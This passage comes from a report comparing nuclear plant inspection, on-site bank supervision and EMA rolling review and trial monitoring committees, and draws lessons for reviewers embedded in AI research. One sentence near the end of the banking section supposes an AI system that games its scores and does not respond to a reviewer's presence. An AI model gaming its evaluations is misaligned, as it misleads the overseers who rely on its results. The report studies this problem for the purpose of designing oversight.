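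GAO's 2004 investigation found that the resident inspectors had known about all the signs of leakage. Until mid-1998, the plant lost no more than about 0.06 gallons of coolant a minute through unidentified leaks. The rate then rose sharply. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate afterwards stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute. Inspectors did not investigate why it was still higher than before because the limit was one gallon a minute. The air coolers near the reactor had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The filters in the radiation monitors also collected rust.

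A FirstEnergy official said that during refuelling in 2000 he showed one resident a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The resident did not remember the photographs but said he would not have considered them significant at the time. The other resident thought he might have read the report and said he would have assumed that the company would clean the head before restarting. According to the company's records, it had cleaned the head, but it had not.

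Others at the NRC knew more about the danger than the residents did. The agency had written to plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988 and about cracked nozzles in 1997, but headquarters had not added these warnings to the inspection programme. The residents told the regional office about the leakage, but the information did not reach a specialist who might have understood it. The agency's system for grading findings made this worse, because from spring 2000 inspection reports could discuss only problems that were more than minor, and a leak below the limit did not qualify. The signs therefore disappeared from the reports while the NRC continued to rate FirstEnergy a good performer.

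The missing information mattered when the NRC had to decide whether to shut down the plant. After large cracks turned up in another plant's nozzles in 2001, the agency asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until April 2002. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's Inspector General later found that a report the residents had reviewed in 2000, in which the company described the corrosion, never reached headquarters and played no part in this decision. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004), a senior NRC official accepted that the agency as a whole had failed.

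The NRC then required closer examination of reactor heads and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. It also used the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to teach them to be more questioning. Inspectors had to follow up three to six of a plant's known problems in depth each year, and residents had to report on trends every six months, so that managers might recognise a larger fault from several small ones.

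The Inspector General argued in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) that the remedies concentrated on boric acid and did not address the underlying communication failures. GAO recommended that the NRC develop a method for detecting a gradual decline in safety and specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC rejected both recommendations, partly because it thought that looking for early signs of decline would involve it in managing the plants. Resident inspectors' complaints in the 2013 survey suggest that they still had trouble getting expert help.

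### Fixed equipment and written limits

A nuclear inspector has advantages that a reviewer of automated research lacks. A plant's main equipment stays in place for decades, so an inspector who spends two years learning it can use that knowledge for several more. The plant also has written limits on things like leakage, so an inspector can identify a violation without first settling a scientific argument. AI safety research has no such agreed limits, and its models and methods can change within months.

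But the limits also led the inspectors at Davis-Besse to misjudge the leak. They compared it with the one gallon a minute that the rules allowed, when a comparison with the plant's earlier leak rates would have shown that the rate had more than doubled. A reviewer of AI research could make the same mistake by accepting a passing test score without asking why it had changed.

The residents also had years to reconsider what they had seen. A reviewer of a 60-hour research project has much less time and may need to reach a specialist the same day. Inspectors at Davis-Besse could go anywhere but did not understand what the rust meant, so access alone was not enough.

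### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has recently reduced its inspections in response to a 2024 law and a 2025 presidential order. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the agency's executive director, put routine inspection at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site. In July 2025, inspectors began completing only the minimum number of checks in each procedure. That change and others the commissioners approved in March 2026 reduce inspection by 38%, which would leave about 1,250 hours at such a site. In April, the commissioners also approved plans to halve the resources for security inspections.

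King wanted to keep at least two residents at every plant because daily observation helps detect problems early. Most of the other changes reduce the work of regional specialists or hand some of it to residents. The main engineering inspection will take 175 hours every three years, down from an average of 280 hours a year under the previous programme. Inspectors will carry out one of the radiation inspections remotely. In a further *Staff Requirements* memorandum (Herrera, 2026), the commissioners told staff to train residents for the specialist areas they will take over. This training is especially important because the residents at Davis-Besse lacked specialist knowledge.

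The agency also halved the team that checks how well a plant finds and corrects its own faults, from four people to two. The team will visit every three years instead of every two, although the staff had observed that this inspection procedure produced more findings than any other. The NRC had strengthened another part of the same procedure after Davis-Besse.

Two further changes affect what happens after an inspector finds a problem. Several White findings together will no longer move a plant into a category with closer oversight. The agency also raised the threshold for documenting minor problems, over the formal objection of at least one staff member. Companies must still correct these problems, but fewer will appear in inspection reports. A similar filter helped hide the warning signs at Davis-Besse, so resident inspectors will need another way to tell specialists about small, recurring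 problems.

King justified the cuts with evidence that plants have become safer. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s. The average yearly number of findings more serious than Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in the previous 15 years, though some of that decline came from changes in how the agency grades security problems. Shutdowns are a better measure because they do not depend on an inspector's judgement. These trends cannot show how much inspection contributed to the improvement, or how safe the plants will be with less of it.

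The NRC plans to review the new engineering inspections after two years and to assess the combined effect of its reforms later. A September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated that combined effect on safety and independent oversight. The new programme applies to every large operating reactor, so the NRC will again have no comparison group. It also cannot judge the result by the number of minor findings, because the higher threshold will reduce that number even if the plants do not change.

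## On-site bank examiners: what statistical studies found

Economists have been able to estimate how closer supervision affects a bank because some American banks get far more of their supervisors' time than others. This gives researchers a comparison group, which nuclear inspection lacks. Banks also file detailed accounts every quarter, and enough of them have failed for researchers to study the causes.

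Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks whose deposits it insures.

### How a team supervises a large bank

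For many years, American supervisors judged a bank mainly by an annual examination of its loans and other assets on a particular date, which was close to a retrospective audit. According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), supervisors also began to assess how well a bank managed its risks in the 1990s, because banks were inventing new products quickly.

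The law still requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank each year, or every 18 months for some smaller banks. At a large bank, a dedicated team spreads this work over the year. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) counts 28 banks in the OCC's programme for the largest institutions. The core team for each of these banks works either in OCC offices or inside the bank. The FDIC examines 55 banks continuously and about 2,850 others at a single point in time.

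According to Hirtle and Kovner's *Bank Supervision* (2020), such teams read the bank's internal reports, meet its auditors, risk managers, executives and directors, and check transactions against the bank's own policies. During the year, they also examine particular subjects in depth, such as commercial lending, and send the bank a letter after each examination.

At the end of the cycle, the team writes a full report and rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, the ability to meet withdrawals and exposure to market prices. Examiners use their judgement to combine these into an overall rating, which stays confidential. A poor rating can prevent a bank from buying another bank or entering a new business.

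When examiners find a fault, they usually issue a confidential demand for correction, which the OCC and the Federal Reserve call a "matter requiring attention". The bank proposes a plan and a date, and the examiners check its progress. If the bank does too little, the agency can take informal enforcement action, such as obtaining a written commitment to fix specific problems. The agency can then move to formal orders and fines.

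Bennett notes that British regulators tend not to station staff inside banks. They presumably rely more on scheduled meetings and the documents banks send them. None of the main studies compares Britain with the United States, but one compares on-site and off-site examinations within the United States.

### The same bank in a different district

Supervisors spend the most time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing banks that receive more supervision with those that receive less would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle and colleagues found that holding companies with poor ratings received two to three times as many supervisory hours as highly rated ones. To measure the effect of supervision, they needed banks that got extra attention for a reason unrelated to their condition.

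They found that reason in the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. The staff in each district supervise the holding companies based there. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized company could therefore be among the largest in one district but not in another.

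Time records from 2006 to 2014 showed that supervisors concentrated on the few largest banks in their own district. The top five or so received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and rating would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched each of these banks with two similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts, and compared the banks' results from 1991 to 2014.

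The share of loans on which borrowers had fallen behind was 0.48 percentage points lower at the top banks than at the others, or about a quarter lower. The top banks' return on assets varied only 60% as much over time. Both gaps widened when the whole industry was doing badly. The top banks were as profitable as the others and grew no more slowly. The researchers estimate that 20% more supervisory hours makes a bank's earnings 9 to 10% less volatile, which protects it about as well as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

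The evidence on earnings is stronger than the evidence on bad loans, because the result for bad loans was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The biggest bank in a small district may also have advantages unrelated to supervision, such as loyal customers. The researchers matched banks on their share of local deposits and, in a further test, on market value, but could not rule out such advantages as an explanation.

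A larger problem for drawing conclusions about embedding is that the method excludes the giant banks, because no bank of similar size ranks lower in another district. The largest top-ranked bank in the comparison had just under $100 billion in assets, while the banks where the OCC keeps examiners continuously on site are at least five times that size. The time records also don't show what supervisors did with their hours, so the study is stronger evidence for closer attention in general than for keeping examiners on site.

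### The supervisors who did not move to Dallas

In 1983, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas that September, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of the remaining 11 worked in the field, and they shared responsibility for almost 500 institutions.

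Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment because it changed supervision for reasons unrelated to the condition of the institutions. They compare how institutions in the Dallas district and those elsewhere changed after the move. The rules for federally chartered associations were the same across the country, so a difference between the two groups would point to the loss of supervisors.

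Associations in the Dallas district rapidly bought riskier assets. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in commercial property, land development and similar investments had risen about seven percentage points more than at associations elsewhere. They also grew 15 to 21% faster.

The associations' reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, improved slightly relative to associations in other districts. But they had inflated it with items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to associations elsewhere. A supervisor who looked only at the reported capital ratio would have concluded that they were becoming safer.

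At the start of 1986, the other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. The extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, although they had no previous knowledge of the institutions. Largely because of what they found, the district sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. Reviewers evidently do not always need years of familiarity to be effective, though many of the faults were probably easy to find after two years of neglect.

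By then, the associations already held the bad investments. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. They derive this rough estimate from the relationship between risky assets and failure in other districts. Regulators were also slower to close insolvent associations in the Dallas district. Associations that failed there had about three times the odds of having been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier.

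Oil prices were falling in the same period, and Texas was notorious for reckless property lending, so the researchers tested whether either explained the increase in risk. Associations in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the main result. Commercial banks in the Dallas district, which had the same local economy but different supervisors, showed no comparable increase in risk.

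This study is the strongest evidence that supervision changes what banks do, but it compares ordinary supervision with almost none. The supervisors who resigned had made routine visits to the associations and were not based there, so the study does not show what resident examiners add beyond such visits. The associations had also just been allowed by law to make kinds of loans that most of their managers did not understand, and supervision may matter more then than when a business is settled.

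### What examiners learn on site

In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) investigated whether supervisors learn more about a bank than an outsider could work out from its accounts. They used 25,245 confidential ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023, and predicted each rating from the company's accounts, its previous rating and, for companies with publicly traded shares, market data. These predictions explained 70 to 80% of the variation in ratings. The researchers attribute the rest to examiners' private information and judgement.

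If access gives examiners private information, their ratings should differ from the predictions more often when they have more access, and the researchers found that they did. They rounded each prediction to a whole grade, and the average difference was 0.219 grades. If nearly all the differences were of one grade, about 22 ratings in 100 differed from the prediction. About three fewer per 100 differed when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank, and about three fewer when the examination took place off site. When both applied, about seven fewer differed than in a nearby, on-site examination.

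The effect of working on site appeared mainly at privately held banks. Investors and analysts already study banks with traded shares, so an examiner has less to add there.

Supervisors might have sent nearby examiners to the banks that were hardest to judge. To check this, Beyhaghi and colleagues compared examinations of the same bank by different examiners. Distance still mattered, but the effect of working off site weakened, perhaps because few banks switched between the two kinds of examination. The study therefore supports being near a bank more firmly than being inside it, which somewhat weakens the case against supervising from the regulator's own offices, as British regulators prefer to do.

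A rating that differs from the prediction may also be worse. When the researchers tested the effect of access, they measured the size of the difference and ignored its direction. An examiner who had become friendly with a local bank's managers and rated the bank too generously would also raise the average difference, and the test cannot distinguish this from an examiner who learned something useful.

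Banks' later behaviour provides a little evidence of whether examiners' ratings were right. A rating one grade harsher than predicted led a bank to reduce its assets by 5.9% and raise its capital ratio by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. But a bank has to take a harsh rating seriously even when the examiner is wrong, so these changes don't show that the rating was right. The results for unexpectedly lenient ratings are more informative. The share of bad loans at those banks later rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.3%. Either the examiners had missed a problem or their leniency had encouraged the banks to take more risk.

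A bank's rating also depends on who examines it. An examiner whose ratings of other banks averaged one grade harsher than predicted would be expected to rate the next bank about a quarter of a grade harsher than another examiner would. Examiners as a group were most lenient during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, toughest in 2014, and lenient again in the years before several banks failed in 2023.

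### Looking for capture

Government auditors have mostly looked for capture by examining the agencies' safeguards, while economists have looked at supervisors' decisions and banks' results.

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that OCC examination teams did not have to record the internal discussions behind their decisions and had to delete drafts of important documents. If a bank had talked a team out of a finding, a later investigator might have found no record of it. The OCC judged its own risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners changed banks. It agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations but eventually carried out seven.

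The FDIC had better rules but did not always follow them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) reports that managers sometimes did not clearly document why they believed a bank had dealt with a problem. Both reports identify places where capture could have gone unnoticed, but neither measures how often it occurred.

Economists are less worried about capture. Hirtle and Kovner describe the evidence on whether supervisors' career prospects influence their decisions as mixed, and say that recent work suggests capture may not play a large role in the United States and Europe. The study of Federal Reserve districts found that the banks with the most supervisory contact took less risk, the opposite of what we would expect if contact made supervisors more lenient.

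These reassuring findings come largely from researchers at the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks. Its economists wrote all three of the main studies above, and Hirtle and Kovner wrote their survey at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Insiders dominate this research partly because the ratings and time records are confidential, which also makes the results hard for outsiders to check. In addition, an average effect can hide a few bad cases.

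GAO interviewed 109 examiners for its 2024 report. Examiners at two of the four FDIC-supervised banks it selected for these interviews said managers had changed or deleted important findings without consulting them. One examiner in charge learned that findings had been removed only after seeing the final report. Examiners also described possibly inappropriate informal meetings between banks and case managers, the FDIC officials who coordinate a bank's supervision.

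Case managers do not always work on site. In these accounts, people further from the bank removed findings written by the people closest to it. A reviewer's managers can also be too close to the company. GAO chose the banks deliberately, and some had unusually persistent problems, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common this is.

### Rotation, cooling-off periods and horizontal reviews

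Rotation is the most familiar remedy. The Federal Reserve and the OCC require examiners in leading roles at large banks to move every five years, half the limit the NRC now sets for its resident inspectors. The FDIC rotates its examiners in charge but not the case managers of large banks. GAO reports that when it recommended the FDIC consider rotating case managers too, the FDIC objected that they are themselves a defence against capture. GAO repeated its recommendation in 2026, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

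Some examiners are consistently more lenient than others, even without capture, so rotation also keeps any one bank from having a lenient examiner for many years. But it does not stop a manager from deleting examiners' findings.

To address that problem, the OCC and the Federal Reserve hold *vetting meetings*, where examiners, specialists and managers discuss a finding before anyone makes a significant change to it. Since GAO's 2019 report, OCC examiners must also record why a proposed demand for correction did not reach the bank. These records make it possible to compare what the team found with what the agency told the bank.

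A cooling-off period prevents departing examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a set time has passed. The FDIC must also review an examiner in charge's working papers for signs of bias if they take a job at a bank they examined in the previous 18 months. But in 2020, GAO found that the FDIC had no system for learning where departing examiners were going. The FDIC began asking them in 2021.

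In a *horizontal review*, supervisors examine the same issue at several banks at once. The Federal Reserve does this in its stress tests, which estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession. Comparing banks helps supervisors recognise good practice and unusual risks. It may also reduce cultural capture, since a team that has grown used to its bank's bad habits must defend them to colleagues who know other banks.

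Horizontal reviews need records that staff can compare across banks. When GAO asked the FDIC for data on its less serious recommendations, FDIC staff had to compile the data by hand from examiners' spreadsheets. An FDIC analyst said that this way of keeping records had made it harder to recognise related problems at different banks. By August 2025, the FDIC had built systems to track the recommendations centrally.

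### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors noticed the problems at Silicon Valley Bank in California but acted too late. GAO reports that the Federal Reserve had identified numerous concerns there as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not completed it when the bank failed in March 2023.

Signature Bank failed in the same month. Over the previous five years, the FDIC had identified problems with the bank's liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals. GAO reports an estimated combined net loss of $3.2 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Officials at both agencies have acknowledged that they found weaknesses but did not do enough to make the banks correct them promptly.

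One reason for the delay may have been that the Federal Reserve's standards for how a bank's board should manage risk were only guidance. Under its own rules, the Federal Reserve does not take enforcement action simply because a bank has ignored guidance. The OCC had made similar standards enforceable in 2014. Federal Reserve officials replied that they could already act against any unsafe practice. They did have that legal power, but at Silicon Valley Bank they did not pursue enforcement until the bank was near collapse.

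The Federal Reserve also had no deadline for complex enforcement actions. The OCC tries to present a proposed action within 180 days of starting the examination that revealed the problem. If the Federal Reserve had met that target, Silicon Valley Bank would have received a proposal by January 2023, leaving it only about two months to fix its problems before it failed. An enforcement action in 2019 or 2020 would have been much more useful.

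Bank supervision is slow even when it works properly. GAO's 2024 figures show roughly how long each step takes at large banks, but the figure for corrections covers OCC-supervised banks of all sizes.

| Step | Time allowed or taken |
|---|---|
| OCC sends its findings after finishing fieldwork | 45 days expected |
| Federal Reserve sends its findings after closing an examination | 60 days expected, met in 56% of cases at one large bank |
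| Bank sends the OCC a plan for correction | 30 days |
| OCC accepts that the bank has corrected the fault | 72% of cases within two years |

After the failures, the FDIC told examiners to consider stronger action whenever a serious problem remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. RegReport's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23* (2024) quotes GAO's criticism that this change would have required examiners to consider stronger action against Signature Bank as early as 2019, but would still have let them decide against it. GAO wants Congress to consider triggers that would force regulators to act on signs such as poor management before a bank starts losing capital.

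### Applying the evidence to research

The Federal Reserve allows 60 days for sending its findings, which would be too slow for a reviewer of automated research, because an AI system could complete 24 consecutive 60-hour projects in that time. The reviewer would have to report a serious fault the same day and write the formal letter later. The company would also need to decide in advance which faults require it to stop using a result. Silicon Valley Bank received warnings for years, but there was no firm point at which supervisors had to act.

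The Dallas study offers the best reason to think that outside reviewers could influence an AI company. Bank managers took more risk when supervisors left and stopped when new ones arrived. Managers of AI companies also face commercial pressure to take risks, so they might be more careful if someone regularly examined their decisions. But bank supervisors could also restrict a bank's growth or fine it, and none of these studies separates the effect of these powers from the effect of being examined. An evaluator who can only look and report may therefore have less influence.

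A reviewer's presence may discourage deliberate risk-taking, but it will not lead researchers to correct flaws they don't know about. The reviewer has to find those flaws, and the banking studies provide little evidence of how well examiners do this. An AI system that games its scores also may not respond to a reviewer's presence as a bank manager would, so the reviewer might have to persuade the company to change how it trains or monitors the system.

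The evidence on private banks is more encouraging, because on-site examiners added the most information where outsiders had the least. AI companies publish little about unfinished research, so an embedded reviewer could learn a good deal that an outside one would miss. Testing whether the reviewer interpreted it correctly would be harder than in banking, where borrowers eventually repay their loans or default.

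Economists studying bank examiners have had to rely on old district boundaries and an office move, because a regulator can hardly leave randomly chosen banks unsupervised. An AI company could run a better test by assigning reviewers to some research projects at random, leaving comparable projects to its usual checks, and having a separate team replicate a sample of results from both groups.

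## Reviewing medical research while it runs: rolling review and trial monitoring committees

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors mostly check how a company runs its business. Medical reviewers spend more of their time on research results, so their work is closer to reviewing automated research. They can begin before the research is complete, either as regulators carrying out a rolling review of a new medicine or as members of a committee monitoring a clinical trial, though neither group works at the company.

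### A vaccine's route through rolling review

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the European Union usually gathers all its evidence and sends it to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in a single application. During the COVID-19 pandemic, EMA instead reviewed the evidence for vaccines as companies produced it, a process called rolling review. According to *COVID-19 made the impossible possible* (Marinus, Mofid and colleagues, 2022), the US drug regulator has offered a form of rolling review since 1988, and EMA had already used it for vaccines in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

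EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021) gives the dates for the rolling review of BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine. A task force of experts from EMA and national regulators decided in July 2020 that the vaccine qualified for rolling review, and on 25 September it agreed that the review could start. BioNTech sent its laboratory and animal studies on 5 October, and the first review cycle began the next day. Two lead assessors wrote reports, the task force discussed them, and EMA's committee for human medicines adopted an interim opinion on 6 November.

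On the same day, BioNTech sent its data on the vaccine's quality and manufacture. In this second cycle, the assessors drafted a list of questions for the company. Under EMA's procedure, a company must deal with the questions from one cycle before the next can begin. The committee adopted its second interim opinion on 30 November, and BioNTech formally applied for authorisation that day.

Neither cycle was devoted to the main clinical trial, although BioNTech sent extra material between the official steps. The assessors therefore seem to have done most of their work on the trial in the three weeks after the application. By then they had reviewed much of the other evidence, so they could concentrate on whether the vaccine worked and was safe.

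They still had questions in December. BioNTech answered some of them at a meeting with EMA's specialists in biological medicines. The committee also asked for more data and, after receiving it, arranged an extra meeting for 21 December, eight days earlier than planned, according to a statement published by Cyprus's Press and Information Office. At that meeting the committee recommended authorisation. The European Commission, which makes the legal decision, granted it the same day.

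EMA stationed no staff at BioNTech or Pfizer. Wathion (2023), EMA's deputy executive director until 2021, recalls in *EMA's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* that all the meetings took place remotely. Inspectors assessed two American factories remotely too. Neither company could sell the vaccine in the EU until the Commission had approved it. Rolling review therefore combines concurrent review with prior approval, and is meant to shorten the wait for that approval.

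### How much time it saved

The European Parliamentary Research Service counts 21 days between application and authorisation for Pfizer-BioNTech, 36 for Moderna, 17 for AstraZeneca and 23 for Janssen, compared with a standard 210 working days. This comparison overstates the time saved, because EMA had started reviewing all four vaccines before the companies applied. EMA began with AstraZeneca's on 1 October 2020. Reuters' *EU regulator starts real-time review of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine candidate* (2020) dates the start of Moderna's review to 16 November, and EMA (2020) announced the start of Janssen's on 1 December.

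| Vaccine | Rolling review before application | Application to authorisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 55 days | 21 days | 76 days |
| Moderna | 15 days | 36 days | 51 days |
| AstraZeneca | 103 days | 17 days | 120 days |
| Janssen | 77 days | 23 days | 100 days |

Of the four vaccines, Moderna's had the shortest rolling review and the longest wait after the application, while AstraZeneca's had the longest review and the shortest wait. Four vaccines are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this if rolling review mainly moves work earlier. EMA said that it could finish Moderna's assessment within weeks only because it had already reviewed some of the data.

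Even the 120 days for AstraZeneca compare well with the normal procedure. Marinus and colleagues give the standard limit as 210 active days, which excludes time EMA spends waiting for a company's answers. The Commission then normally takes 30 to 60 days to decide, but it authorised each of these vaccines within a day of EMA's recommendation.

Factors other than rolling review also contributed to the difference. EMA had shortened its timetable for COVID-19 treatments to less than 150 working days, and assessors put other work aside. The vaccines received conditional authorisations, which let a company supply some of the evidence later. All four vaccines went through rolling review, so no similar vaccine from the same period shows how long EMA would have taken without it.

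British and American regulators also allowed the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine a few weeks before EMA did. Wathion attributes this to the broader scope of EMA's approval. The American regulator at first checked test results for each batch before distribution, and the British authorisation covered a limited number of batches. EMA's opinion covered all future production, so its committee wanted more assurance that the factories could make the vaccine consistently.

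### Staff time and unfinished evidence

Marinus and colleagues found from EMA's published reports that the vaccines it had approved by November 2021 went through one to three cycles, each lasting 16 to 45 days. They want regulators to use rolling review for other serious diseases too, but acknowledge that it put a heavy load on both regulators and companies. All of them worked for Sanofi, a drug company that would benefit from faster approvals.

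The regulators were less enthusiastic about making rolling review routine. In *COVID-19 Lessons learned*, EMA and the heads of the national agencies (HMA) reviewed their own performance. From 2020 to 2023 they handled 58 rolling review packages, more than half of them in 2021, and received 13 applications for new COVID-19 medicines. Some companies had asked for a review too early and then could not produce the data they needed for an application. Assessors spent time on these products while other medicines waited.

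Claessens, Beirne and colleagues (2025) heard similar complaints when they interviewed 18 people from industry, regulators and other public bodies for *Future-Proofing European Pharmaceutical Regulatory and Market Access Practices*. Regulators said that rolling review increased the total time they spent on an application, even though the result came sooner. Several public officials thought the data had often been immature. Only three of the 18 worked for authorities that approve medicines, so the interviews are a better guide to the kinds of problem that arose than to how common they were.

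CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine is the clearest example of a long rolling review that ended without authorisation. EMA started reviewing it on 12 February 2021, and CureVac withdrew it on 11 October, shortly after the sixth review cycle began. According to EMA's *Questions and answers on end of rolling review for CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), the main trial had shown only modest efficacy, and some questions about the vaccine's quality remained open. CureVac said it wanted to concentrate on a different COVID-19 vaccine programme.

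EMA had reviewed CureVac's vaccine for eight months without reaching a recommendation. The review did not commit EMA to approving it, which is some reassurance to anyone worried that reviewers will become attached to a project they have followed from the start, though only a limited one because CureVac withdrew before EMA had to decide.

That fear came up in the interviews. One industry participant praised regulators for "largely sitting alongside us" while the company analysed its trial data. Another worried that such close involvement blurred the line between evaluating a product and helping to develop it. These regulators were working remotely, so reviewers can become closely involved in a project without moving into the company's offices, and rotating them between buildings would not address this risk. A better safeguard might be to bring in an assessor who had not taken part in the earlier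 cycles before the final decision.

By 2026, the EU still used rolling review mainly in emergencies. The agencies had concluded that they might also review data in steps for a limited number of high-priority medicines, if they selected the medicines strictly and turned away premature submissions. Wathion wrote that the network of regulators was "not at all equipped" for wider use without substantially more staff and money.

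The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a new medicines law would let EMA assess complete sections of the evidence for exceptionally promising medicines before the rest was ready, a process called *phased review*. EU lawmakers agreed on a compromise version of the wider law in December 2025 and published the text in March 2026. In *EU Pharma Package* (May 2026), the law firm Sidley expected the law to be formally adopted by the end of the year and many of its provisions to apply two years later.

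### Committees that see the results first

Rolling review starts when a company has something to submit, whereas a *data monitoring committee* can look at a trial's results while the trial is still collecting them. The committee's members, usually doctors and at least one statistician, take no part in running the trial and have no financial stake in the treatment.

In many trials, the patients, their doctors and the company do not know who is receiving the new treatment and who is receiving a placebo. A separate statistician prepares tables that compare the two groups, and only the committee sees them. The committee meets every few months and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The company or public body responsible for the trial makes the decision, but it would find it hard to justify continuing after the committee had advised it to stop.

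The committee therefore knows more about the results than the company does. An embedded evaluator would not have that advantage, even with access like an employee's. Keeping the company ignorant is useful because managers who saw a disappointing interim result might be tempted to change how they measured success.

Medthority's *EMA starts rolling review of mRNA 1273 for COVID-19* (2020) reports that the US National Institutes of Health appointed the monitoring committee for Moderna's vaccine trial, which had more than 30,000 participants. In November 2020, the committee told Moderna that the vaccine had met the efficacy criteria in the trial's protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial begins, with an estimated efficacy of 94.5%.

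The committee had looked at the first 95 cases of COVID-19. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *European Medicine Agency (EMA) starts rolling review of mRNA-1273 COVID-19 vaccine*, Moderna planned its final analysis for 151 cases and more than two months of follow-up. A trial can continue after a good interim result, and the company can prepare its application while researchers collect more evidence on safety.

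### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Testing results before a trial ends can increase the risk of a false alarm. Researchers often call a difference between two groups significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance only 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. If they test an ineffective treatment once, at the end of the trial, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they also test it along the way, and stop as soon as a result is significant, that chance rises above 5%.

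Suppose a committee looks five times, each time after another fifth of the patients have finished. Let *X*₁ to *X*₅ be the results from the five groups of patients considered separately, on a scale where an ineffective treatment gives an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At look number *k*, the committee combines all the results so far:

**Z*ₖ* = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X*ₖ*) / √k**

A result is significant at the 5% level if *Z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Over the five looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, nearly three times the intended 5%. It would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the looks were independent, but each look includes the data from the one before, so false alarms often occur together. The correlation between the fourth and fifth looks, for instance, is √(4/5), or about 0.89.

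The chance of a false alarm keeps rising with more looks at the data. If a committee kept collecting data and testing it forever, it would eventually get a false alarm even if the treatment did nothing. The chance rises faster across separate experiments on ineffective treatments, because they share no data and each can produce a false alarm independently.

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of a false alarm from looks at one trial | Chance of at least one false alarm from separate experiments |
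|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

### Stopping boundaries

The usual solution is to set a *stopping boundary* before the trial begins. This is a stricter standard for each look, chosen so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. One method, named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses the same standard at every look. With five looks, a result must be significant at about the 1.6% level.

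Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts extremely strict and relaxes with each look. With five looks, the required significance levels are about 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.84%, 2.3% and 4.1%. A trial stops at the first look only if the result is overwhelming, and the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks. Many committees prefer this boundary because early results come from few patients and can change a lot.

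The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, for example, gave either the drug propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 people in the United States who had recently had a heart attack. Its committee planned seven looks at the data, with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the second look, in October 1979, fewer people had died on propranolol and *Z* was 2.24. That would have been significant in a single test, but the boundary at that point was 3.86, so the trial continued.

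*Z* stayed above 1.96 at the next three looks but did not reach the boundary. At the sixth look, in October 1981, *Z* was 2.82 and the boundary had fallen to 2.23. The trial stopped nine months early. By then 7.2% of the people on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo.

In hindsight, the drug was probably already working, and people went on receiving a placebo for two years after a simple test would have stopped the trial. The committee could not have known this in 1979. If it had tested the results seven times without correcting for the repeated looks, an ineffective drug would have had roughly a one in six chance of appearing to work. The boundary cannot remove the conflict between protecting the patients in the trial and getting a reliable answer for everyone else, but it makes the committee decide how to balance the two before it sees any results.

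Committees also treat a boundary as guidance. They may stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would require for benefit, or continue past a boundary to learn more about side effects. A trial that stops early for benefit tends to overestimate it, because the trial is more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look good.

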